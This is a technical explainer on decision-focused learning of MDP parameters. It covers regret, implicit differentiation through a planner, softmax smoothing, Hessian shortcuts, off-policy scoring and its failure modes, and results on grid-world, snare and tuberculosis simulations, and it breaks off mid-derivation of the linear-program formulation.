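# Decision-focused learning of MDP parameters and behavioral models of other agents

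## What does it mean to train a model on the decisions it leads to?

Decision-focused learning is a way of training a machine-learning model whose predictions are used to make a plan. Researchers usually train such a model for accuracy, then compute the best plan for its predictions. Decision-focused learning instead scores the model by how well the resulting plan does in the real problem. The idea comes from finance and operations research (the mathematics of routing, scheduling and allocation). Since about 2019, researchers have also applied it to sequences of decisions and to games against an opponent.

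### Planning with a part missing

The usual mathematical model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for each such step. In a treatment programme, the states might be stages of a patient's health and the actions a home visit or no visit. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it earns,

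$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\beta$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a small MDP with no gaps in it, standard algorithms compute a policy of the highest possible value.

Real planners often have gaps. Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, give the examples of a tuberculosis programme that lacks the probabilities with which a new patient's health will change, and of a ranger service that lacks the poaching risk in places it has never patrolled. What both do have is features: the patient's characteristics, the terrain. So they can train a predictor on past cases, where they have records, and apply it to new ones, where they have only the features. Write $\theta^*$ for the true missing parameters, $x$ for the features, and $m_w$ for a predictor with adjustable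 weights $w$. The prediction is $\theta = m_w(x)$, and planning with it yields a policy $\pi_\theta$ that would be optimal if $\theta$ were correct. But the world runs on $\theta^*$, and the policy may therefore fall short. The shortfall is its regret:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = V_{\theta^*}(\pi^*) - V_{\theta^*}(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true parameters. Both terms measure value in the true problem. What the planner expected to earn, going by its own prediction, does not enter.

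Two-stage learning trains the weights to make the prediction accurate, for instance by minimizing the squared error $\|m_w(x) - \theta^*\|^2$, and uses the planner only after training. If the data contain recorded transitions instead of the parameters themselves, it maximizes the likelihood of those transitions under the model. Decision-focused learning uses the same predictor and planner but trains the weights to minimize regret. Since $V_{\theta^*}(\pi^*)$ does not depend on the weights, this is equivalent to maximizing the true value of the policy the planner produces.

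Training on regret requires some information about the true MDP. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, assume that the true transitions and rewards are available for every training case, so they can compute regret directly. Wang and colleagues have only trajectories from an earlier policy, so they rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data collected under a different policy.

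Decision-focused learning also keeps the model. One could instead train a network to map features directly to actions, without predicting $\theta$. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, place their method between that approach and ordinary model fitting. They point out that a direct mapping often needs a lot of data, because it must learn what an optimizer would have worked out from the structure of the problem. They add that in practice one would typically want to optimize a weighted mix of accuracy and decision quality.

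### A safe action and a risky one

A problem with one state and one step is enough to show the difference. The planner chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 5, and a risky one, which gives 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The risky action is the right choice because its expected reward is 6. The planner does not have the true probability and must use an estimate. It takes the risky action whenever the estimate is above 0.5, because the expected reward it calculates is then more than 5.

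| Estimate | Error | Predicted worth of risky action | Action taken | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.11 | 4.9 | safe | 5 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 9.5 | risky | 6 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 | risky | 6 | 0 |

By squared error, 0.49 is about ten times better than 0.95. By regret it is worse. A two-stage learner that had to choose between the two estimates would keep 0.49 and lose a unit of value each time it acted; a decision-focused learner would keep 0.95, which is badly wrong about the world and right about what to do. It would also be indifferent between 0.95, 0.60 and 0.51, since the regret is 0 for every estimate above one half and 1 for every estimate below. (A function that is flat except for one jump has no useful slope, and this makes training through the planner harder than it sounds.)

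Accuracy still matters. The exact estimate has zero regret, and an estimate within 0.1 of the truth cannot lead to the wrong action here. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) states that for problems with a linear objective, regret is at most the prediction error multiplied by the size of the set of feasible decisions. In the example, an estimate of 0.49 misjudges the worth of the risky action by 1.1, so the regret can be at most 1.1, and it is 1. Zero prediction error therefore implies zero regret, but the converse fails because many wrong predictions lead to the same decision as the right one.

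Two predictions with the same squared error can lead to decisions of different quality, because squared error does not measure whether an error changes the decision. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of choosing one of two items whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Predicting 1.5 and 3 gives a squared error of 1 and selects the right item. Predicting 2.5 and 2 gives the same squared error but selects the wrong item, for a loss of 0.5. Predicting 1.5 and 4 doubles the squared error but still selects the right item, because overrating the better item does not change the choice.

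### When the two kinds of training part ways

Decision-focused learning would be unnecessary if models could predict perfectly. Donti and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that all models make errors and training determines where those errors fall. Maximizing likelihood also determines where they fall, but the likelihood objective doesn't depend on what the predictions are used for.

The clearest source of unavoidable error is misspecification, where the true relation lies outside the model family. Liu illustrates this with a driver who must choose between a road of fixed cost 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather, summarized by a number $x$. The true cost follows a curve, but the model is a straight line. The best-fitting line crosses a cost of 1 at about $x = 4$, while the right place to switch roads is near $x = 1$, so the best-fitting line selects the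 wrong road for every $x$ in between. A line that fits much worse overall but crosses at the right point gives nearly optimal choices. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, found the same pattern in shortest-path experiments, where the advantage of training on decision error generally grew as the model became more misspecified. However, they also proved that with full knowledge of the data's distribution and no restriction on the model, least squares also minimizes the decision error, as long as the average costs have a single best decision.

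Researchers can vary misspecification gradually by limiting a model's capacity. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* describes a 2021 experiment in a small MDP that tightened a bound on the size of the model's parameters until the model could no longer represent the true dynamics. A model trained on the returns of the policy it produced then led to higher returns than one trained on likelihood. The researchers computed the returns exactly, without sampling, so a shortage of data cannot explain the gap.

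Limited data can also make the two objectives disagree, because a model fitted to a small or noisy sample will be wrong somewhere even if its form is correct. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, report that their decision-based training beat the two-stage approach when data were scarce. But Liu points to theoretical results showing that decision-focused training can learn more slowly when the model is well-specified, because the decision filters out much of the information in the data. In the safe-or-risky example, regret depends only on whether an estimate is above or below one half, whereas squared error depends on its distance from the truth. Scarce data alone is thus a weak argument for training on decisions, but it becomes a better one when there is also reason to doubt the form of the model.

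In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) trained the same neural networks twice on several allocation problems, once on prediction error and once on the decisions they led to. In one problem, an advertiser chooses 10 of 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible, and must predict the probability that each channel reaches each customer. A one-layer network trained on squared error led to choices that reached about 46 customers on average. The same network trained on decisions reached about 73, although its squared error was some 17 times larger. Its predictions of each channel's total reach were far too high (never below 13, where most true figures were below 1), but they rose and fell almost perfectly with the true figures. This was enough to choose well, because choosing the best ten channels depends mostly on their order.

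In the same experiment, Wilder and colleagues also trained a random forest, a more flexible kind of model, in the ordinary two-stage way. It too reached about 72 customers, and it had the lowest squared error of all. The features in this synthetic problem were rich enough for near-perfect reconstruction, and when a model can get close to the truth, training it for accuracy is enough to produce good decisions. On a matching problem built from real citation data, where the features could not support accurate recovery, the random forest averaged 3.7 correct matches and the best decision-focused network averaged 6.2. The argument from unavoidable error predicts roughly this pattern.

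However, decision-focused learning takes more computation to train than two-stage learning. As Mandi and colleagues note, the learner has to solve the planning problem for every training example on every pass through the data. It also has to work out how the solution changes with the prediction. Two-stage learning needs neither step, and it lets one team build the forecast while another builds the planner. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), two-stage learning remains the dominant approach in many applications.

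### From trading to games

*Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1998) describes an early version of the idea. Bengio trained a neural network to manage a portfolio of 35 Canadian stocks by maximizing trading profit after transaction costs instead of minimizing the squared error of its forecasts, and argued that this suits scarce, noisy data and models with few free parameters. According to Donti and colleagues, nearly all the work that followed stayed within finance for almost twenty years. In 2017 they applied the idea to stochastic optimization, where one makes a single decision under a predicted probability distribution, and Elmachtoub and Grigas independently applied it to problems with a linear objective. Wilder and colleagues extended it to discrete choices in 2018, under the name decision-focused learning. Donti and colleagues had left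 problems with many rounds to future work; *DT²* (2026), a paper on simulated copies of real systems, lists Futoma and colleagues in 2020 and Wang and colleagues in 2021 among those who brought the method to MDPs. Meanwhile, research on security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over targets that an attacker may strike, had found the same mismatch between accurate predictions and good decisions. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) offered an explanation of why an accurate model of the attacker may not be enough to find the best defense, and Perrault and colleagues later trained the attacker model on the defender's own utility.

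### What can be missing

In the work of Wang and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, the missing part is a feature of the environment, such as how a patient's health changes or what reward a location yields. These quantities do not depend on what the planner predicts or intends, though a patient's chance of recovery may depend on the treatment.

Other agents are a different kind of unknown because they respond to the decision-maker's actions. A poacher responds to where the rangers go, and a driver responds to what another car does. The model therefore has to predict a response to each plan under consideration, including plans that nobody has tried. Game-focused learning is decision-focused learning of a model of another player, where the model is scored by the learner's own utility in the game.

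The goal itself can also be missing. A machine that acts for a person may have no written reward function to plan with, only the person's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from that behavior, using an assumption about how people's choices follow from what they want. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes how far this inference can tolerate a false assumption. An unknown goal also makes it harder to train on decisions. The regret formula uses the true reward function to score the policy, but here the predictor is supposed to supply that function. Wang and colleagues could leave the rewards out of a grid world and still train on decisions because their trajectories recorded the rewards that the earlier policy had received. A person's behavior comes with no such record.

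## How is a predictor trained through the policy it produces?

Wang and colleagues train their predictor on MDPs that come with trajectories, which are records of the states, actions and rewards that occurred under an earlier policy. They test it on MDPs that have only features. The predictor estimates the missing parameters of an MDP, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then finds a good policy for it by simulated trial and error.

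To train the predictor on decisions, one has to know how a small change in its weights would change the score of the final policy. The weights determine the prediction $\theta$, the prediction determines the policy $\pi_\theta$, and the policy determines the score, written Eval. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{d\pi_\theta}\;\frac{d\pi_\theta}{d\theta}\;\frac{d\theta}{dw}.$$

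The last factor is the derivative of a neural network's output with respect to its weights, which standard software computes. The first is also manageable, because the score is an explicit formula in the policy's action probabilities. The middle factor is harder, because it is the derivative of a solver's final policy with respect to the prediction, and the solver may run for thousands of updates (10,000 rounds in the simplest experiment).

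### How an optimal policy moves with the prediction

One way to get that slope is to differentiate through each of the solver's updates, but the calculation then depends on the solver. Wang and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which requires only the final policy and a condition that the policy satisfies.

Let $\pi$ stand for the numbers that define a policy, such as the weights of a network, and let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the planner's objective, for instance the expected reward in the predicted MDP. At the optimum the objective has zero slope:

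$$\nabla_\pi J_\theta(\pi_\theta) = 0.$$

This is true for every $\theta$. If the prediction changes a little, the optimal policy must change with it so that the slope stays at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\theta$ therefore gives

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J_\theta(\pi_\theta) + \nabla^2_{\pi} J_\theta(\pi_\theta)\,\frac{d\pi_\theta}{d\theta} = 0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{d\pi_\theta}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\pi} J_\theta(\pi_\theta)\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J_\theta(\pi_\theta).$$

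The Hessian $\nabla^2_\pi J$ contains the objective's second derivatives with respect to the policy parameters and measures its curvature. The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J$ measures how much a change in the prediction changes the objective's slope at the old optimum. The formula in effect divides this change in slope by the curvature, so the policy has to move much further to bring the slope back to zero when the objective is nearly flat than when it has a sharp peak.

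The derivation assumes that the policy changes smoothly with the prediction, that the Hessian is invertible and that the solver has found an optimum. A policy that always takes the action with the highest predicted value violates the first assumption, because it switches abruptly when the predicted values of two actions cross. Wang and colleagues therefore use a softmax policy during training, which takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its predicted value. After training, the planner can use any solver and any kind of policy. Reinforcement learning solvers often stop short of the optimum, but Wang and colleagues argue that the error in the gradient stays bounded if the objective is smooth and the Hessian is far from singular.

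### The safe-or-risky choice with a softmax policy

The one-step problem from the previous section shows the formula at work. The safe action gives 5, the risky action gives 10 with a true probability of 0.6, and the planner has an estimate $\theta$ of that probability. Let $q$ be the probability with which the policy takes the risky action. A softmax policy at temperature 1 is the one that maximizes predicted reward plus entropy (a measure of randomness):

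$$J_\theta(q) = 10\theta q + 5(1-q) - q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $10\theta - 5 = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so $q = 1/(1+e^{-(10\theta-5)})$. The Hessian is $-1/(q(1-q))$ and the mixed derivative is 10, so the implicit formula gives $dq/d\theta = 10\,q(1-q)$. In the true problem the policy is worth $5(1-q) + 6q = 5 + q$, whose derivative with respect to $q$ is 1. The gradient of true value with respect to the estimate is therefore also $10\,q(1-q)$.

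| Estimate | Probability of risky action | True value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.475 | 5.48 | 2.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.731 | 5.73 | 1.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.953 | 5.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.989 | 5.99 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 0.993 | 5.99 | 0.07 |

With a hard choice, the regret was flat on both sides of one half, so the learner had no gradient to follow. With a soft choice, an estimate of 0.49 gets a large gradient toward higher values, where the planner favors the better action. At 0.95, the gradient is close to zero because the decision is already nearly right.

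But the gradient is still positive at the true probability, 0.60, and stays positive all the way to 1, so training on value alone would push the estimate toward 1. This happens because the softmax planner takes the inferior safe action 27% of the time even when given the exact probability, and the predictor can only make it more decisive by exaggerating the gap between the two actions' values. If the true probability were 0.4, the gradient would be negative and training would push the estimate toward 0. A predictor trained this way may therefore be systematically wrong even when it could have learned to predict accurately, so its output is not reliable as a probability.

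Wang and colleagues set the amount of smoothing with a temperature that multiplies the predicted values, the inverse of the usual convention, and they use 0.1 in their grid world. In the example above, that setting would smooth the policy so much that an estimate of 1 would produce the risky action only 62% of the time. Too little smoothing brings back the flat regions, and a setting that works at the start of training may not work later. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) analyzes a related effect in methods that smooth a decision by perturbing the predicted costs. If those costs grow during training while the perturbation stays fixed, the smoothed decision turns back into the exact one.

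### Two conditions for an optimal policy

In a real MDP, the objective $J$ can take more than one form, depending on how we state that a policy is optimal. Wang and colleagues derive the gradient for two of these forms.

The policy-gradient version takes $J_\theta(\pi)$ to be the expected discounted reward in the predicted MDP, which the optimal policy maximizes. The Bellman version works with a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $Q$ is right, it agrees with itself from one step to the next: the value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The Bellman error of a trajectory is the total by which this fails,

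$$\delta_\theta = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \Big[ Q(s,a) - r_\theta(s,a) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a') \Big],$$

and $J_\theta$ is half the expected square of this error, which the solver minimizes. Here the numbers in $\pi$ are those that define the value function, from which the softmax then reads off a policy.

Both versions use the same implicit formula, but the policy gradient depends on reward along the paths that the optimal policy takes, while the Bellman error measures how consistent the values are throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why, in their experiments, the Bellman version tended to do better when the recorded data came from random behavior, and the policy-gradient version when the data came from near-optimal behavior.

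### Estimating the derivatives and inverting the Hessian

Each objective is an expectation over all possible trajectories, which can't be written out when states are continuous. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the derivatives by simulating trajectories in the predicted MDP under the finished policy (100 in each experiment) and averaging a formula over them.

For the policy-gradient version the formula comes from a standard identity. Let $p_\theta(\tau,\pi)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the derivative of an expectation can itself be written as an expectation. With

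$$\Phi_\theta(\tau,\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=i}^{h} \beta^j\, r_\theta(s_j,a_j)\,\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which credits each action with the rewards that come after it over $h$ steps, the slope of the objective is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\pi \Phi_\theta]$. Differentiating a second time gives

$$\nabla^2_\pi J_\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\pi\Phi_\theta\,\nabla_\pi \log p_\theta^\top + \nabla^2_\pi\Phi_\theta\big],\qquad
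\nabla^2_{\theta\pi} J_\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\pi\Phi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta^\top + \nabla^2_{\theta\pi}\Phi_\theta\big].$$

The first term in each bracket appears because changing the policy or the prediction also changes which trajectories occur. Averages over sampled trajectories are unbiased estimates of both matrices. The Bellman version has a similar pair of formulas. Near the optimum, its Hessian is approximately $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\pi\delta\,\nabla_\pi\delta^\top]$, because the remaining terms are multiplied by the Bellman error $\delta$, which is close to zero there.

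The Hessian is still too large. The policy network in the snare problem described below has roughly 7,000 weights, so its Hessian has nearly 50 million entries, and the learner must compute a new one for every training case at every step. Wang and colleagues estimate that the full computation takes more than a day for a single training run of 100 passes through the data, so they try two shortcuts.

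The cruder one replaces the Hessian with a multiple of the identity matrix, $cI$, where $c$ is negative for the policy-gradient version and positive for the Bellman version. This throws away all information about curvature except its sign. The other shortcut keeps the products of first derivatives, which are cheap, and replaces only the true second-derivative terms with a constant. With $n$ policy parameters and $k$ sampled trajectories, the approximate Hessian is

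$$\nabla^2_\pi J_\theta \approx cI + UV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are tall, thin matrices with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, one column for each trajectory. The Woodbury identity, a standard result in linear algebra, gives the product of the inverse with any vector $g$, and nobody has to write the large matrix out:

$$(cI + UV^\top)^{-1} g = \frac{g - Uz}{c},\qquad\text{where } z \text{ solves}\quad (V^\top U + cI)\,z = V^\top g.$$

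(The published paper prints a minus sign in front of $V^\top U$, where the identity has a plus.) The only matrix left to invert is $V^\top U$ plus a constant, which is $k \times k$ (100 by 100 instead of 7,000 by 7,000). The amount of computation now grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$ or faster. Zhao and colleagues later reduced computation in another way, by recasting the planning step as a linear program.

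### Keeping some of the predictive loss

The method does not drop accuracy altogether. At each step the update to the weights is

$$\Delta w \;\propto\; \frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{dw} - \lambda\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dw},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary two-stage loss and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The score has many local optima in which training can get stuck, and the gradient that passes through the planner is noisy because it rests on sampled trajectories, a source of noise that the predictive loss does not have. When they varied $\lambda$ in the snare problem, a small amount usually helped, and a large amount pulled the method toward two-stage learning and sometimes made it worse. The "decision-focused" results below are thus results for a mixture, of the kind that Donti and colleagues had expected people to want in practice.

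A regularizer weight of 0.1 does little to reduce the exaggeration in the safe-or-risky example. If the regularizer is the squared distance from the true value of 0.6, training converges where $10\,q(1-q) = 0.2(\theta - 0.6)$, at an estimate of about 0.985. With a weight of 1, it converges to about 0.81. The regularizer stabilizes training, but the predictions can still be far from the true values.

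Later work changes the balance during training. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) starts from a direction halfway between the two gradients and gradually shifts toward decision quality, on the grounds that an untrained predictor gives the planner poor inputs and yields weak, erratic decision gradients.

### Scoring a policy from old records

Computing the first factor in the chain rule requires a score for a policy that nobody has tried. A tuberculosis programme can't test thousands of policies on its patients, so the score has to come from records collected under the old policy. Importance sampling computes this score by giving more weight to the records in which the old policy did what the new one would probably do, and less to the others.

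Suppose that someone facing the safe-or-risky choice tossed a coin 100 times to pick an action, took each action 50 times, and found that 30 of the 50 risky choices paid off. To evaluate a policy that takes the risky action 90% of the time, we give each risky record the weight $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and each safe record the weight $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted average reward is $(1.8 \times 300 + 0.2 \times 250)/100 = 5.9$, which is exactly the policy's value. We lose some information by weighting the records unevenly. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 61 here, so the 100 records are about as informative as 61 equally weighted ones.

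Over several steps the ratios multiply. For trajectory $i$ up to step $t$, the weight is

$$\rho_{it}(\pi) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_{it'} \mid s_{it'})}{\pi_{\text{beh}}(a_{it'} \mid s_{it'})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{beh}}$ is the policy that produced the records. The score is then

$$\text{Eval}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{h} \beta^t\, \frac{\sum_i r_{it}\,\rho_{it}(\pi)}{\sum_i \rho_{it}(\pi)} \;-\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{ESS}}}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}(\pi)}},\qquad
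\text{ESS}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{h} \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_{it}\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_{it}^2}.$$

The first part of the score is a weighted average of the recorded rewards at each step, and the second is a penalty that grows as fewer records support the estimate. Wang and colleagues took the score from *POPCORN* by Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020), who added the penalty after the estimate alone showed "unusably high variance" on hospital data.

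The method therefore uses simulated trajectories from the predicted MDP to estimate how the policy would respond to a change in the prediction, and recorded trajectories from the real MDP to estimate whether that response would be an improvement.

### Ways in which the score can mislead

Suppose the old policy took the risky action only twice in 100 decisions and it paid off both times, which happens with probability 0.36. The weighted estimate for a policy that always takes the risk is 10, but the policy's true value is 6. The effective sample size is 2, and the penalty lowers the score by an amount that depends on a constant the researcher chose, not on the size of the error.

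Longer problems make this much worse. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the error bound for the basic estimate grows with $\sqrt{C^H/n}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $H$ the number of steps and $C$ the largest ratio between the new and old action probabilities. Their example has one state and two actions, and the recorded actions were chosen by coin flip. A policy that always takes the same action matches a 20-step record about once in a million, although a modest data set would be enough to learn everything about this problem. They add that weighted versions of the estimate behave in much the same way.

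When a policy is scored on medical records, very few patients may count towards the estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a treatment policy for sepsis and tried to score it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a course of treatment that matched the policy and so got any weight. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167. In the same data, a weighted estimate close to the one above ranked "never treat anyone" above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The patients whose records matched that policy had received neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs, and they had been less ill to begin with.

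*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) still reports effective sample sizes of about 1 to 2 out of 500 for learned policies. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found an effective sample size of 0.21% among 44,894 patients from a larger stroke registry, ruled out importance sampling, and fitted a value function to the records instead. The estimated improvement over the doctors was small but statistically significant. It shrank and lost its significance once Rhee removed the part of the reward that could be predicted from patients' condition on arrival. A learner trained to maximize the first estimate would have been optimizing an artifact of which patients get which treatment.

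Training on such a score is also riskier than using it only for evaluation, because the optimizer may find policies that score well by exploiting gaps in the data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an example with many possible actions. In half of the starting states, one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0. In the other states, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best possible policy averages 0. But if data are scarce, a learner can choose an unrecorded action in every state where the recorded rewards were zero or worse. Those records then get zero weight, so only the rewards of 1 count and the estimate is 1. The policy may actually earn −5 in the states where every reward is negative. A validation set doesn't reliably reveal this, because the estimator makes the same mistake there. A penalty on variance may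 also fail to prevent it, because avoiding the recorded actions in a few starting states hardly changes the variance or the effective sample size.

The setup of Wang and colleagues offers some protection. Their policies have to be optimal for some predicted MDP, so the learner cannot choose the action in each state freely, and each MDP has a single starting state, so there are no bad starting states to avoid. But when outcomes are random, a policy could still depart from the records after bad luck and follow them after good luck, so that later rewards would come mostly from the lucky trajectories. As a side effect, the penalty favors policies that resemble the recorded behavior. Because the gradient runs through to the predictor, the penalty also favors predictions under which such policies look optimal.

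### Three simulated problems

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic problems.

The first is a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent has 20 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite corner. The reward is about 5 at the destination, about −10 at cliffs, which make up one cell in five, and about 0 elsewhere. These rewards are the missing parameters.

In the second problem, a ranger looks after 20 sites and visits one at each step. Poachers place a snare with a probability of about 0.8 per step at a fifth of the sites and about 0.1 at the rest. The ranger gains 1 for removing a snare and loses 1 otherwise. The snare probabilities are missing. The ranger can't see unvisited sites, so the state is the ranger's belief about where the snares are.

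The third problem has five simulated tuberculosis patients, who should take medicine every day for 30 days, and a health worker who can check on one of them each day. The reward is the number who take it, and the missing parameters are the probabilities with which each patient starts or stops, based on published adherence data with an invented effect for the visits. (The trial of such a method in a real health programme comes later.)

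The features were made by feeding the true parameters into a random neural network and adding heavy noise to its output. The predictor was a small network with one layer of 16 units. One would expect decision-focused learning to have an advantage when the features are noisy and the model is weak. Each run used 7 MDPs for training, 1 for validation and 2 for testing, with 100 trajectories per MDP, and the recorded behavior was either random or near-optimal. The table gives the average test score over 30 runs, along with what an appendix describes as standard errors.

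| Problem and recorded behavior | Two-stage | Policy gradient, identity | Bellman, identity | Policy gradient, Woodbury | Bellman, Woodbury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −12.0 ± 1.3 | −11.7 ± 1.2 | −9.6 ± 1.4 | −11.2 ± 1.2 | −11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Grid, near-optimal | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.7 ± 0.8 | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Snares, random | 0.8 ± 0.3 | −0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
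| Snares, near-optimal | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tuberculosis, random | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 39.1 ± 1.7 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 38.6 ± 1.6 |
| Tuberculosis, near-optimal | 38.7 ± 1.6 | 40.7 ± 1.7 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

Both Woodbury versions have a higher average than two-stage learning in every row. In the snare problem, the identity versions lost all four comparisons. Three of the losses were by only 0.1, but on random data the policy-gradient version scored −0.1 against 0.8 for two-stage learning. A bad enough approximation of the Hessian can therefore make training on decisions worse than two-stage learning. In the grid world, however, an identity version has the best score in each row. Wang and colleagues guess that a noisier gradient sometimes helps the learner escape a local optimum. The result may also be due to chance, since the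 differences are about as large as the errors.

Many of the gains over two-stage learning are also small relative to the standard errors. Intervals of one standard error around the averages for two-stage learning and the Woodbury versions overlap or touch in every row except the snare problem with near-optimal data, where the policy-gradient version scored 4.8 and two-stage learning scored 3.7. For tuberculosis, part of the spread comes from differences between the simulated patients in different runs, which affect every method, so a run-by-run comparison might show a clearer difference than the averages do. All twelve comparisons favor the Woodbury versions, but they are not independent, because each two-stage average is used in two of them.

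The numbers in the table are off-policy scores, including the penalty, and not the rewards that the policies would earn. Because the problems are simulated, it was possible to run each policy and count its reward. The decision-focused methods trained on this same score and the two-stage method did not, so some of their advantage could come from policies that the records happen to support better. One cannot tell from the table how much comes from that and how much from better decisions.

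The training curves show that a mismatch between predictive accuracy and decision quality does not fully explain two-stage learning's poor results. In the grid world with near-optimal data, two-stage learning reached a low predictive loss but scored poorly even on the training MDPs, as one would expect from such a mismatch. In the snare problem with random data, it did well on both measures in training but scored poorly on the test MDPs. With only seven training MDPs, the two-stage predictor had apparently learned something that did not generalize to new parks. The Woodbury versions generalized somewhat better, though it is unclear why.

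## Why do the gradients vanish, jump or cost too much, and what repairs them?

An MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, and there are only finitely many such policies. The planner chooses each one over some range of predictions. True regret is therefore piecewise constant, as in the safe-or-risky choice. It stays the same within a range and jumps where the policy switches.

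The softmax policy of the previous section avoids this by smoothing the planner's choice, but it leads to exaggerated predictions and a large Hessian. Zhao and colleagues keep the exact planner and write the MDP as a linear program. This gives an easily computed formula for how the plan changes with the prediction, but the formula causes new problems, which they then address.

### The MDP as a linear program

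Consider a clinic whose patients are either ill or well. A month in good health is worth 1, and patients who are well stay well. An untreated ill patient recovers within the month with probability 0.1. Treatment costs 1 a month and raises that probability to 0.4, but the clinic has to predict this number. Half of the patients start out ill, and the discount factor is 0.9. Treating is the better policy whenever the recovery probability with treatment is above about 0.31, so the clinic should treat.

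The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$y(s,a) = \Pr(s_0{=}s,\, a_0{=}a) + \beta\,\Pr(s_1{=}s,\, a_1{=}a) + \beta^2\,\Pr(s_2{=}s,\, a_2{=}a) + \dots$$

The value of the policy is then the sum of $r(s,a)\,y(s,a)$ over all states and actions, which is linear in $y$. Not every set of numbers $y$ is possible, because every visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from somewhere else. If $\gamma(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, this means that

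$$\sum_a y(s,a) = \gamma(s) + \beta \sum_{s',a'} P_\theta(s \mid s',a')\, y(s',a') \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

These equations are also linear in $y$, so we can write them as $H_\theta y = \gamma$. Planning then means maximizing $r_\theta^\top y$ subject to $H_\theta y = \gamma$ and $y \ge 0$.

A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region. A corner has at most as many positive entries as there are equations, and here there is one equation per state. Zhao and colleagues assume that the process can start in any state, so every state also needs at least one positive entry. Each corner therefore uses exactly one action per state and corresponds to a deterministic policy. The columns of $H_\theta$ for those actions form the square basis matrix $H^B_\theta$, and the positive entries $y^B_\theta$ satisfy $H^B_\theta\, y^B_\theta = \gamma$.

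As long as the policy doesn't switch, this equation continues to hold when the prediction changes, so one can differentiate both sides and solve for the change in $y$:

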